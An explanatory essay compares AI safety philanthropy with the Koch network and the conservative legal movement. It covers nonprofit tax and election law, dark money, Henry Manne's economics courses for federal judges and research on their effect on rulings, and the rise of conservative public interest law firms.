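# The Koch network and the conservative legal movement as precedents for AI safety funding

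## What a donor-built policy network is and what the comparison claims

A donor-built policy network is a set of organisations, funded largely by a few donors, that produce ideas, trained people and advocacy to change policy. From the 1940s on, wealthy American conservatives funded professorships, seminars for judges, think tanks, student societies, law firms and grassroots groups. Since about 2015, a few donors with technology fortunes have funded think tanks, fellowships, legal research and advocacy concerned with severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists, officials, scholars and the funders themselves have compared the two efforts, sometimes as an accusation against the AI donors and sometimes to learn from the conservative example.

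### The networks

The conservative legal movement consists of the scholars, lawyers, organisations and funders who worked from the 1970s to move American law to the right. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, the political scientist Steven Teles writes that conservatives turned to law schools, professional networks, public interest law firms and the courts after finding that winning elections did not easily undo what liberals had achieved in the law. The movement's best-known organisation is the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers and law students. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (2009), the law professor Ilya Somin draws on Teles to give a reason why such a movement needs donors. Voters and interest groups may demand a change in the law, but demand does not by itself supply the trained advocates, law firms and judges who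 can bring it about.

The Koch network consists of the organisations founded, funded or coordinated by the industrialist Charles Koch, his late brother David and their fellow donors. It is concerned with taxes, regulation and elections as well as the courts, and it includes Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group with staff and volunteers in many states. It shares some donors and grantees with the conservative legal movement, but neither is part of the other.

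*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, defines AI safety as the study, practice and governance of AI systems to keep them in line with human goals and prevent unacceptable threats to human flourishing. The dangers include AI-aided biological weapons, cyber attacks and systems that escape human control. The paper distinguishes the field from AI ethics, which focuses more on discrimination, transparency and inequality, although the two overlap. The AI safety funding network consists of the donors who pay for work on severe AI risks and the groups they support, including the organisation that runs the Horizon fellowships, which place AI specialists in government offices and think tanks. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife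 Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, takes Coefficient Giving's advice on grants.

Much of this funding grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) gives the classic example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes mosquito nets that cost very little compared with the lives they may save. By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe could kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. Some effective altruists concluded on these grounds that risks from AI deserved their money.

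### From a donor to a decision

Suppose a donor sets aside $10 million because she wants the federal government to regulate some risky technology. She puts it into a foundation, which gives $1 million a year to a think tank that also has other funders. The think tank publishes a study of the technology and trains a fellow who joins the staff of a Senate committee a year later. When the committee takes up the subject, the fellow already knows the study, and its main proposal ends up in a draft bill. The foundation also funds a public interest law firm, which files a brief in a related court case. Nobody has paid a senator or a judge, and the donor may never have met one.

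Tax law and election law govern each step differently. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report for Congress, sets out the rules for tax-exempt organizations. Numbers such as 501(c) refer to sections of the tax code, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the federal tax agency.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Election work | Who learns the donors' names |
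|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with few sources of money | A 20% tax from the first dollar | None for or against a candidate | The IRS and the public |
| Donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring 501(c)(3) | Within the sponsor's own limit | None for or against a candidate | The IRS, if the sponsor is a public charity |
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) with broader support | Limited | None for or against a candidate | The IRS |
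| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, if it is not the main activity | Nobody as a rule, though the IRS may ask |
| Super PAC | Outside its purpose, which is election spending | Unlimited, without coordination with candidates | The public, through the election regulator |

Our donor's foundation has to spend about 5% of its assets each year on grants and other charitable work, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules*, so $500,000 would satisfy the rule in the first year. She could have used a donor-advised fund instead. According to the IRS, the sponsoring organisation would then legally control the money she gave, though she could still advise on where it goes. The fund could also give her more privacy, because a public charity that sponsors donor-advised funds can black out the names of large contributors on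 the return it publishes, while a foundation must let the public see them.

Foundations have good reason to avoid lobbying. Besides the 20% tax, Chung lists a further 100% tax on lobbying money that a foundation fails to recover or otherwise correct in time, and penalties for managers who knowingly approve the spending. A foundation also may not earmark a grant to a public charity for lobbying, according to the accounting firm CLA's *Essential Tax Guidelines for Managing a Grant-Making Private Foundation*. The IRS's *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999) also describes taxes on grants to individuals made without the agency's prior approval, and on grants to groups other than public charities made without adequate supervision. It is therefore easiest for a foundation to give to a public charity, which then chooses its own researchers and fellows.

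The think tank may lobby a little. A charity can elect an "expenditure test", a sliding scale that the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lays out: 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A think tank that spends $2 million a year may thus put

$$100{,}000 + 75{,}000 + 50{,}000 + 25{,}000 = \$250{,}000$$

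into lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that into appeals to the general public. Above the allowance it pays a 25% tax, and if it habitually spends more than one and a half times the allowance it loses its exemption. Few charities use the scale; Chung cites an estimate of less than 2% of those eligible. The rest live with an older and vaguer rule, that lobbying may be "no substantial part" of what they do, and courts apply it case by case.

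The limit is less restrictive than it seems, because much influence on policy falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. Chung's examples include nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social issues that doesn't address specific legislation, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with agencies and courts on matters other than legislation. The law firm's brief doesn't count toward its limit. The think tank's staff are lobbying if they press a senator to introduce their draft bill, but ordinarily not if an aide reads their study and writes the bill herself. Urging the Senate to confirm a judge also appears to count as lobbying, although arguing a case before that judge does not.

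A donor who wants to fund more lobbying than a charity may do can give to a 501(c)(4). She generally gets no tax deduction, but the group may lobby without limit for its cause. Many organisations run one of each kind side by side, an arrangement the Supreme Court pointed to in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), when it upheld the cap on charities' lobbying. The Court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise lobbying, not prevented it, since a group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and take deductible gifts for everything else through a charity. It is less certain how much election work a 501(c)(4) may do. The law is usually read to mean that such work must not be the group's primary activity. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied a test that may prove stricter, though Chung doubts that the difference will matter much.

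The last form on the list, the super PAC, comes from election law. *Registering as a Super PAC*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission, defines it as a committee that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees for independent political activity. It may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. The form dates from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision freed companies and unions to spend on election advertising and an appeals court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, struck down limits on contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) traces both rulings and notes that super PACs must still report their contributors.

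However, they report whoever gives them the money, which may be another organisation. If our donor gives to a 501(c)(4) and the group then gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the group. This is the usual route for dark money, which is political spending by groups that need not name their donors to the public. The Nation (2026) traced one such chain in a Texas Senate primary. Contours Inc., a nonprofit, gave $2.9 million to the committee Government That Works, which gave $3.75 million to the main super PAC behind the Democrat James Talarico. Contours does not disclose its donors, so the filings trace the money no further back. Republicans use the method too, and in the 2026 midterms they gained more from it, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026).

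A 501(c)(4) that buys the advertising itself has somewhat heavier disclosure duties. If an advertisement explicitly urges a vote for or against a candidate, the group must name anyone who gave more than $200 to further such spending. If the advertisement only mentions a candidate shortly before an election, the duty is weaker, according to the Congressional Research Service, because donors who didn't specify a purpose for their gift can sometimes go unnamed.

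People have long disagreed about whether the law should require more disclosure. The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, puts dark-money spending above $1.9 billion in 2024 and proposes that groups which spend more than $10,000 on elections or judicial nominations name their large donors. Earlier versions of the bill have failed since 2010. The Brennan Center's *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (2026) also wants to end dark money, but it warns that publishing personal details too widely exposes people to harassment and violence. In 2021 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the Koch network, persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names.

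### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who calls the AI safety network a new Koch network may mean that the two are built alike, with donors paying for research and training, trainees taking posts close to decisions, and advocacy groups pressing similar proposals from outside. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, describes such a chain, linking Open Philanthropy's money to the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Researchers can use grant records and career histories to test how closely the two networks match. Campos and Schiff think the AI safety sector may most resemble other projects led by elites, such as the nuclear safety community and the open-source internet community.

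A different claim is that building such a network is an illegitimate use of wealth. Critics' reasons vary. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reports concern about the reach of a billionaire-funded ideology, though some interviewees accept that longer-term AI risks belong in the policy debate. The opinion newsletter Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that a fake grassroots movement is targeting conservatives. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, raises concerns about conflicts of interest, because staff who grew rich at AI companies now give to organisations that evaluate those companies.

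A similar structure alone doesn't prove any of these charges. If it is wrong in itself for rich people to pay for scholars, fellowships and law firms, then it is wrong for everyone who does so, including the donors behind the liberal legal organisations that conservatives set out to match. A critic who does not want to go that far has to name a further wrong, such as secrecy or private gain, and show it in each network separately. A network's structure doesn't determine how open it is, since an AI donor could copy the Koch network's organisation exactly and still publish every grant.

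Others advise copying what worked, and they need not sympathise with conservative aims. Al Gore called Teles's book an "essential road map" to how conservatives organised, and the law professor Michael Avery recommended it to his liberal and progressive colleagues in the hope of a revival on their side. R. Shep Melnick, reviewing the book for a conservative journal, thought grant-makers could learn from it to plan for the long term.

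But a donor who follows this advice is betting that the conservative organisations caused their movement's success, and a structural resemblance to AI safety funding does not show that they did. Conservative lawyers may have won partly because they had powerful allies in a political party, or because their arguments were good. The philosopher Robert George praises Teles for allowing for the second possibility. Even if the organisations were the main cause, methods that took decades to change the courts may not suit a technology that changes within months. It is also hard to know what to copy. Teles found that the people who built the network had no master plan and learned by trial and error, so a diagram of the result leaves out the failures that taught them how to build it.

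A critic who accuses donors of buying a change in policy must believe that their method works, and so does an adviser who recommends it. A person can consistently believe that the AI safety donors have copied the conservatives well, that the copying will succeed, and that no donor should have such power.

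## How donors trained professors and judges in law and economics, 1946–2005

### Hayek's plan and a post at Chicago

In 1944 the economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, an attack on central economic planning, and Reader's Digest later ran a condensed version. While promoting the book in the United States in 1945, Hayek discussed his plan for an international society of scholars with Harold Luhnow, president of the William Volker Charities Fund, a Kansas City foundation that increasingly supported free-market scholarship. According to the Hoover Institution's *A Special Meeting*, Luhnow encouraged Hayek to make a more concrete proposal, which Hayek sent that August. Hayek founded the group in 1947 as the Mont Pèlerin Society.

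Hayek advised his allies to set aside short-term political aims and cultivate academics, as well as the journalists, think tank staff and other intellectuals who carry ideas to the public. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he granted that intellectuals have little power to turn their opinions of the moment into decisions, but he thought they had influence over longer periods by shaping what other people come to regard as reasonable. A donor who accepted this had to pay for work that might not change any law for decades.

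Volker money also helped bring the economist Aaron Director to the University of Chicago Law School in about 1946. Hayek arranged the funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which relies on Teles for this history. Manne (1993), a history by the law professor Henry Manne, credits Director's friends at Chicago with the appointment. They wanted him in the economics department, but it would not hire someone without a doctorate, so they found him a law school position left vacant by another economist's death. Both accounts may be true, but the donor matters less in Manne's.

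The subject that grew up around Director was law and economics, the study of legal rules by their incentives and costs. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, give three standard examples. In contract law, a party who would do better by breaking a contract should be free to break it, as long as it compensates the other side. In criminal law, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection should outweigh what the crime pays, so if the police catch few offenders the penalty has to be severe. In accident law, a person is careless if she left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

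$$B < p \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of an accident without it and $L$ the loss if the accident happens. If a stair rail would remove a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected loss is $200, so a landlord who refuses to install the rail is careless if it costs $150 but not if it costs $300.

Director's office was in the library stacks, where he started reading antitrust opinions and noticed that the judges' economics was often wrong. His colleague Edward Levi invited him to help teach the antitrust course, and his way of analysing cases spread to the school's courses on corporation law, bankruptcy, labour law and tax. Manne writes that until the late 1960s Chicago was about the only place where anyone did serious work of this kind.

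### Manne's courses

Manne, a Chicago graduate, took the subject to other law schools. In 1971, while at the University of Rochester, he began an Economics Institute for Law Professors, a course of three and a half weeks (later two) for 25 professors at a time. Distinguished economists taught them microeconomics, the study of how people and firms respond to prices, and in the early years left the professors to relate it to law themselves. Nearly 600 had completed the course by 1993, when Manne claimed that every major law school in the country had at least one professor with this training. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler 1999) puts the eventual total at over a thousand.

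Henry Butler's article is the fullest description of how the courses worked, but it comes from a sympathetic source. Butler had directed Manne's centre, calls Manne his benefactor and mentor, and held a professorship named after Charles Koch's parents. By his own account, though, he resigned from the centre in anger.

In 1974 Manne founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. He moved it to Emory University in 1980 and to George Mason University in Virginia in 1986. It held conferences for scholars who had mostly been working alone, and by 1980 its newsletter went to more than 1,200 academics. It taught law to economists, and for a time it also ran courses for congressional aides and law review editors. The centre administered the Olin fellowships, which paid for economics students to take a law degree. By Teles's count, 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly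 in law schools. That is a high proportion for any law degree, although people who accept such a fellowship are probably already inclined towards academic life.

The course for federal judges began in November 1976 at a resort on Key Largo, Florida. Manne knew no federal judges at the time. He invited every one with life tenure, offered to pay all expenses and took applicants in the order they applied, so that nobody could accuse him of picking judges who mattered to his donors. He had hoped for 25 judges and got 19. They spent two and a half weeks with a faculty that included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, both Nobel laureates. At group meals the instructors sat at different tables to steer the conversation towards economics.

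From the second course into the late 1980s, there were more applicants than places. By 1990 about 40% of sitting federal judges had attended. The full list of attendees includes two Supreme Court justices, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Of 364 active and senior judges who had taken the basic course by 1998, 220 had also taken an advanced one on statistics, accounting and related methods.

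Manne insisted that he taught economics as a science. When judges asked how to use it in their cases, he told them that was their problem. The faculty included liberals, but George Priest, a law professor who taught on the course, thought their topics kept them harmless: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Samuelson told the judges he was there for ideological balance, then talked about finance and the benefits of free trade. A letter by Robert Carter, a district judge in New York who called himself a social progressive, shows what a liberal judge might take from the course. He thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, and his own views did not change. But after the course he began to weigh social good against its cost, which he had never properly considered before.

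Manne became dean of George Mason's law school and rebuilt it around economics. He hired professors with a background in economics, and two of the older professors took doctorates in it at the school's expense. Every first-year student had to take a long course in statistics, accounting, finance and economics, taught through legal cases. The course was modelled partly on the advanced course for judges. The university later became a major recipient of Koch money.

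The judges' course shrank in the 1990s. Butler suggests several reasons, including heavier criminal caseloads and working spouses who could not leave for two weeks, but he thinks the largest may be that younger judges had already learned the material at law school. If so, Manne's course for professors had reduced demand for his course for judges. The Law and Economics Center later ran three-day courses for up to 30 judges. Manne had always refused to offer such short courses because he thought two or three days of economics would do more harm than good.

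### Who paid for the judges

Manne raised much of his early money from large companies, and he was frank about why they gave it. He told Teles that he wrote to eleven major corporations asking for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust law, and that all eleven paid within weeks. In January 1980 the Washington Post reported on its front page that there were 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer, and noted that companies like these are almost always before a federal judge somewhere. The judges its reporter interviewed praised the course and said that nobody had brainwashed them.

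The federal judiciary's ethics committee responded that August with Advisory Opinion No. 67, which treats a free place at a private seminar as a gift. A judge may accept the gift if other applicants receive the same terms, but she must report it on her financial disclosure form. She may not attend if the sponsor or funder is in litigation, or likely to be, and the seminar's topics are likely to be relevant to the case. The opinion allows a seminar to favour one school of thought, on the grounds that judges hear competing arguments every day and know how to weigh them.

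A strict reading of the litigation rule could have ended the courses, since basic price theory bears on almost any business dispute. Manne avoided this by changing his accounts. He promised the committee's chairman, Howard Markey, that foundations without corporate ties would pay the direct costs of teaching judges, and that corporate gifts would go to overheads and other programmes, such as the course for professors. Corporate money still helped to keep open the centre where the judges studied. A public interest law clinic at Georgetown University petitioned against the courses, objecting to both the funding and the free-market slant of the teaching. Markey refused to investigate, saying that an inquiry into a private educational institution would threaten academic freedom. Manne could now tell hesitant judges that the courses had official approval, and he believed that more of them came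 as a result.

Nan Aron, a liberal critic, later cited an early annual report in which the centre boasted of avoiding the "monotonous political liberalism" of academic economics. That boast is hard to reconcile with Manne's description of the course as neutral science. But even a slanted course might not have changed judges' decisions, and in 1980 nobody could determine whether Manne's had.

### The Olin Foundation and the elite law schools

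The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne. In the early 1980s it began funding programmes, and sometimes whole centres, at the country's most prestigious law schools, starting with Chicago, Yale and Harvard. Their rivals then felt pressure to keep up, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes followed at Pennsylvania, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto.

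Law schools compete for professors and students, so a dean at Columbia could not easily leave a growing subject like law and economics to Yale. Once the first grants had made the subject a mark of a leading school, schools readily accepted later grants. Funding elite schools gave donors a second way to reach judges. Frank Buckley, who later directed Manne's centre, observed that federal judges come disproportionately from top law schools, where by the 1990s they could study law and economics before their appointment.

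The sums were small. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million (more than $9 million in 2017 dollars) to build up law and economics, according to Open Philanthropy. That is about $890,000 a year, roughly what Manne's centre alone spent each year in the early 1990s. Olin remained the field's largest funder for more than a decade afterwards.

James Piereson ran the Olin Foundation for many years. According to Philanthropy Daily's review of Teles's book, he and his counterparts at the Scaife and Bradley foundations gave small grants to many people, expecting most to fail and a few to succeed. They judged recipients largely by personal knowledge and made little use of numerical targets. This approach suited a long academic project and fitted the advice of the Horowitz Report, written for Scaife in 1980, that conservatives should compete in the universities.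 It also left little measured evidence of what the grants achieved.

### What the course did to judges' rulings

The evidence on the judges' course is better because its attendance lists survive. Ash and colleagues linked them to about 200,000 federal appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. Several drafts of the study have circulated since 2017, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published it in February 2026.

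Judges chose whether to attend. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to go, and judges who liked markets may have been keener, so comparing those who went with those who didn't would confuse the effect of the course with the kind of judge it attracted. Ash and colleagues therefore leave judges who never attended out of their main analysis and compare judges who went at different times. Suppose two judges sit on the same court, and one takes the course in 1978 and the other in 1983. If each judge's rulings shift only after that judge takes the course, the course is a likely cause. When the course was full, late applicants had to wait for the next session, so the exact year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck.

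In its basic form, the model is

$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma Z_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijct}$$

where $Y$ is the outcome in case $i$ before judge $j$ on court $c$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_j$ absorbs whatever is constant about the judge, such as a lasting conservative outlook, and $\alpha_{ct}$ absorbs whatever affected the whole court that year. $Z$ is 1 in the years after the judge attended and 0 before, so $\gamma$ measures the change that follows the course, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so colleagues on one court in one year should face similar cases.

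The outcomes moved as follows:

| Outcome after attending | Estimated change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions | Up about a third of a standard deviation, and about half in the years before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting before the course |
| Chance that a convicted defendant goes to prison | Up 6 percentage points | Clear only for non-drug crimes |
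| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% | Sensitive to the choice of model |

The language measure scores how close an opinion's vocabulary is to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Judges who attended did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have absorbed the concepts but not the regression analysis. The sentencing result is odd because the course said little about criminal law, but it fits the deterrence theory described earlier. The weaker effect for drug crimes also fits, since Friedman used to open his lectures by arguing for legalisation.

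The regulatory result matters most for the donors, but it is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 3 to 29 percentage points for the years just around the course. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes show a significant trend in the three years before they attended, which could mean that some were already turning against regulators when they signed up. Ash and colleagues show that this trend disappears under several reasonable changes to the model while the effect remains, but they concede that they cannot rule out that some judges were already shifting. The effect disappears when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years.

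Ash and colleagues have dropped some of their bolder claims. In the abstract of a 2017 draft, they wrote that judges picked up economics language from colleagues who had taken the course, but they now find little evidence of that. A 2022 version reported more lenient antitrust rulings, the outcome Manne's corporate donors had hoped for, but the published study has only about 100 antitrust cases in its main sample and draws no firm conclusion from them. Press accounts of the early drafts, such as The Intercept's (2018), should be read with these changes in mind.

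One striking estimate survives in the latest version, that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The calculation multiplies a 5-point rise in attenders' conservative votes on economic cases by the 40% of appeals judges who attended, and compares the result with a total rise of 20 points:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.2} = 0.1$$

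Ash and colleagues chose the 5-point figure as their most cautious estimate. But its standard error is 7 points, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the tenth is best read as an illustration.

I would still put the balance of evidence behind a real effect on rulings, at least for a few years.

Jacobin's *Right-Wing Economics Courses Are Molding the US Judiciary* (2025) treats judges' economics training as conservative influence over the courts. But an earlier study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training, which suggests that the training helped them get those cases right. Ash and colleagues leave readers to decide, based on their own view of the economics, whether the training is indoctrination or education.

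### Whether the ideas would have spread anyway

Law and economics may have succeeded mainly because it was new and easy to contribute to. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of Chicago's law school, compared the early work to knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat. He remembered articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days, and he joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Ambitious young professors therefore had good reason to take up the subject without a donor's encouragement.

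Manne's own history gives this explanation some support. He lists four events that made the field take off, and only the last is his course for professors. The others are the revival of Chicago's *Journal of Law and Economics* under Ronald Coase, whose article "The Problem of Social Cost" gave the field a common method; Richard Posner's textbook, which applied economics to every branch of law; and a book on accident law by Guido Calabresi of Yale, which showed that the subject was not confined to Chicago.

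Easy research problems in law and economics had been available since the 1940s, but for some twenty years hardly anyone outside Chicago worked on them. They were easy only for people who knew some price theory, and most law professors had trained by reading cases. Manne's course taught them some price theory in a few weeks and introduced them to others with the same interest. The ease of the work therefore explains why they published so much afterwards better than it explains how they got started.

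It also cannot explain why judges changed, since a judge does not need an original idea to keep her job. But judges also learned economics in other ways. When Ash and colleagues include judges who never attended the course in their comparison, its effect on language is no longer significant, apparently because those judges were learning the vocabulary elsewhere. The economist Siying Cao found that in federal district courts, a judge's law school education predicts economic language, but later training courses do not. This conflicts with Ash and colleagues, who find that the course affected district court opinions too. The two results are easier to reconcile if the course sped up a change that law schools were already producing.

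Cao's finding suggests that the professors mattered more than the judges' course, but donors may still have had influence, because they also paid for law and economics in the law schools. By the time Olin's programmes multiplied in the late 1980s, the subject was already entering the mainstream of academic law, and some of the schools Olin funded would probably have taken it up without the money. The earlier gifts, for Director's post and Manne's first courses, probably made more difference, because they came when Chicago was almost the only place to learn the subject.

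## Conservative law firms, the Horowitz Report and the Federalist Society, 1971–2026

Law and economics gave conservatives arguments, but they also needed lawyers to make those arguments in court. In the early 1970s liberals were much better organised to do this. They had developed the public interest law firm, a nonprofit law office that brings cases to advance a cause and relies on donations instead of clients' fees. In *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (2005), the law professor Ann Southworth draws on interviews with 72 lawyers who worked for conservative and libertarian groups to describe how conservatives copied this model.

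### The liberal legal network

The liberal firms learned from two older organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) defended dissenters, and the Legal Defense Fund of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) fought racial segregation. Both represented minorities with little power, whereas the liberal firms claimed to speak for large, scattered groups such as consumers, whose members each had too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

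Charles Halpern worked at a large Washington law firm before he helped found the Center for Law and Social Policy in 1969. According to one of Southworth's interviewees, Halpern had watched colleagues read the Federal Register, the government's daily record of new rules, on behalf of private clients, and he wanted lawyers to do the same for the public. Foundation grants made this possible by paying for full-time staff who could follow one agency for years. By 1976 there were more than 90 public interest law organisations with over 600 lawyers, and the Ford Foundation supported many of the organisations.

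Ford also paid for law school clinics, where students worked on real cases under supervision. From 1965 the federal government funded legal aid for the poor, and some legal aid offices moved from helping individuals to bringing suits meant to change the law. Judges made such suits easier to bring. In 1966, for example, a federal appeals court allowed a church group and local residents to contest the licence of a television station in Jackson, Mississippi.

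The legal establishment was on the liberals' side too. When the IRS temporarily stopped granting charitable status to most public interest firms in 1970, some of Washington's leading commercial law firms and former heads of the American Bar Association pressed it to relent. Public interest law also attracted top students. According to a 1969 press report, none of the 39 graduating editors of the *Harvard Law Review* was likely to go into private practice. Conservatives could raise money from business, but they lacked a comparable supply of talented young lawyers and comparable standing in the profession.

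### The Powell memorandum

In August 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer whom President Nixon would soon nominate to the Supreme Court, sent a confidential memorandum to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby. He warned that the American economic system was under broad attack and named the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as perhaps its most effective opponent. He thought business had neglected the courts, which might matter more than any other institution for social and economic change.

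People still disagree about how much the memorandum mattered. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, in *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), treat it as a call to arms that business answered. The writer Mark Schmitt, in a 2005 article, called its fame a legend and doubted that it was the blueprint for the organisations that followed. In *Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court* (2025), Southworth gives Powell "some credit". She writes that the memorandum circulated widely and that business leaders who welcomed it later founded dozens of legal groups with the help of enterprising lawyers.

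The dates suggest that Powell's influence was modest. He may well have made businesses more willing to fund conservative law firms, but he did not design the firms. At least two conservative legal groups were at work before he wrote: Americans for Effective Law Enforcement, founded in 1966, and the legal arm of the National Right to Work Committee, founded in 1968. Powell wanted the Chamber to be the main voice of business in the courts, but it did not open its litigation centre until 1977. By then the Pacific Legal Foundation had been running for four years in Sacramento. Its founder, Ronald Zumbrun, had served on a task force that carried out welfare reform for Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, and he set up the firm with the state's chamber of commerce.

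### Why the first conservative firms disappointed

By 1978 an umbrella group, the National Legal Center for the Public Interest, had created six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington. Their founders accepted the liberal argument that some interests go unrepresented in court, and applied it to other groups, such as taxpayers and small businesses. They also needed this argument for tax reasons, because the IRS gave a public interest firm charitable status only if it took cases in which nobody had enough money at stake to justify hiring a private lawyer.

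The conservative firms' claim to represent the public interest was hard to sustain while large companies funded them. A lawyer at a liberal firm remarked that Pacific Legal was a public interest firm in the same way that ketchup was a vegetable under the Reagan administration's school lunch rules. Southworth found that the donors' interests often determined a firm's projects, so that it had no settled programme of its own. Most of the firms were also far from the federal agencies they wanted to influence.

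The firms mainly filed amicus briefs, which are arguments that an outsider submits in someone else's case. They therefore had to work with whatever facts and questions the parties had left them, whereas a firm that represents a party chooses the client, gathers the facts and decides which questions to appeal. The early firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits, sometimes deliberately. One founder told Southworth that regulators used to give in to activists to avoid being sued, and that his firm wanted them to expect a lawsuit whichever way they ruled. This approach could slow a regulator down, but it gave judges no new legal principle to adopt.

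### Horowitz's diagnosis

The Sarah Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's main donors, paid the lawyer Michael Horowitz to study the firms. He completed his report in 1980 and later became general counsel of the White House budget office. He complained mainly that the conservative firms had copied the liberal ones without understanding why those firms succeeded. He thought the contest was more about ideas than about winning cases. Law students still believed that they could either serve the public, which meant enlarging the government, or sell out to a commercial firm, and the conservative firms had done nothing to change their minds.

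| What Horowitz found | What he advised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Most firms worked far from federal power | Be present in Washington | The best-known newer firms started there |
| Business donors shaped the work | Donors should give up control, and firms should find clients other than large companies | Foundations let committed lawyers set strategy |
| Firms relied heavily on amicus briefs | Choose compelling cases and clients, and learn how agencies and legislatures work | Many newer firms brought their own cases |
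| "Appallingly mediocre" lawyers | Hire law review editors and judges' former clerks | The Federalist Society gave such students a place to meet |
| Conservatives had no say in choosing judges | Take part in the selection | Conservative lawyers did so from the Reagan years on |

Horowitz spared Pacific Legal and the Mountain States Legal Foundation, in Denver, from many of these criticisms, though he wanted them in Washington as well. Other conservatives agreed that the early firms had failed but drew different lessons. One activist told Southworth that the liberals' real advantage was informal access, such as the Environmental Defense Fund's brown-bag lunches with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, which a firm in Sacramento could never match. Another thought liberals did well in Washington because friendly committees in Congress wrote the laws that liberal firms then enforced.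 Conservatives had no such committees, so he advised them to look for areas such as constitutional law, where they could win without Congress, and the movement won its biggest victories by following that advice.

In the 1980s the foundations withdrew money from many of the early firms and began to coordinate their giving. Southworth names Michael Joyce at Olin, Richard Larry at Scaife and Leslie Lenkowsky at Smith Richardson as grant directors who led this effort. A lawyer who watched them explained that if five foundations know that each is giving $50,000 to the same group, they can expect $250,000 worth of work from it and judge it accordingly. The foundations also paid for research long before there was any case to file. After one lawyer had written a book on how the law should change, a foundation director asked him whether he would like to put its ideas into practice.

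It is hard to tell how much of this change Horowitz caused. The editor Irving Kristol had been urging business donors to invest in ideas since the mid-1970s, and the Olin Foundation had begun to play a large part in the movement in 1977. The report probably confirmed what some donors already suspected. It may have been most useful for naming grantees that should lose their funding, because foundations often find it easier to start funding a group than to stop.

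### The second generation

The Center for Individual Rights, founded in 1989, took a few cases on selected subjects and got unpaid help from lawyers at large commercial firms, a method it borrowed from liberals. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996) it persuaded a federal appeals court to bar the University of Texas law school from considering applicants' race. In 2003 it brought two cases against the University of Michigan to the Supreme Court, winning against the undergraduate admissions system but losing against the law school's. The Court did not rule against race-conscious admissions more broadly until 2023, in another organisation's case.

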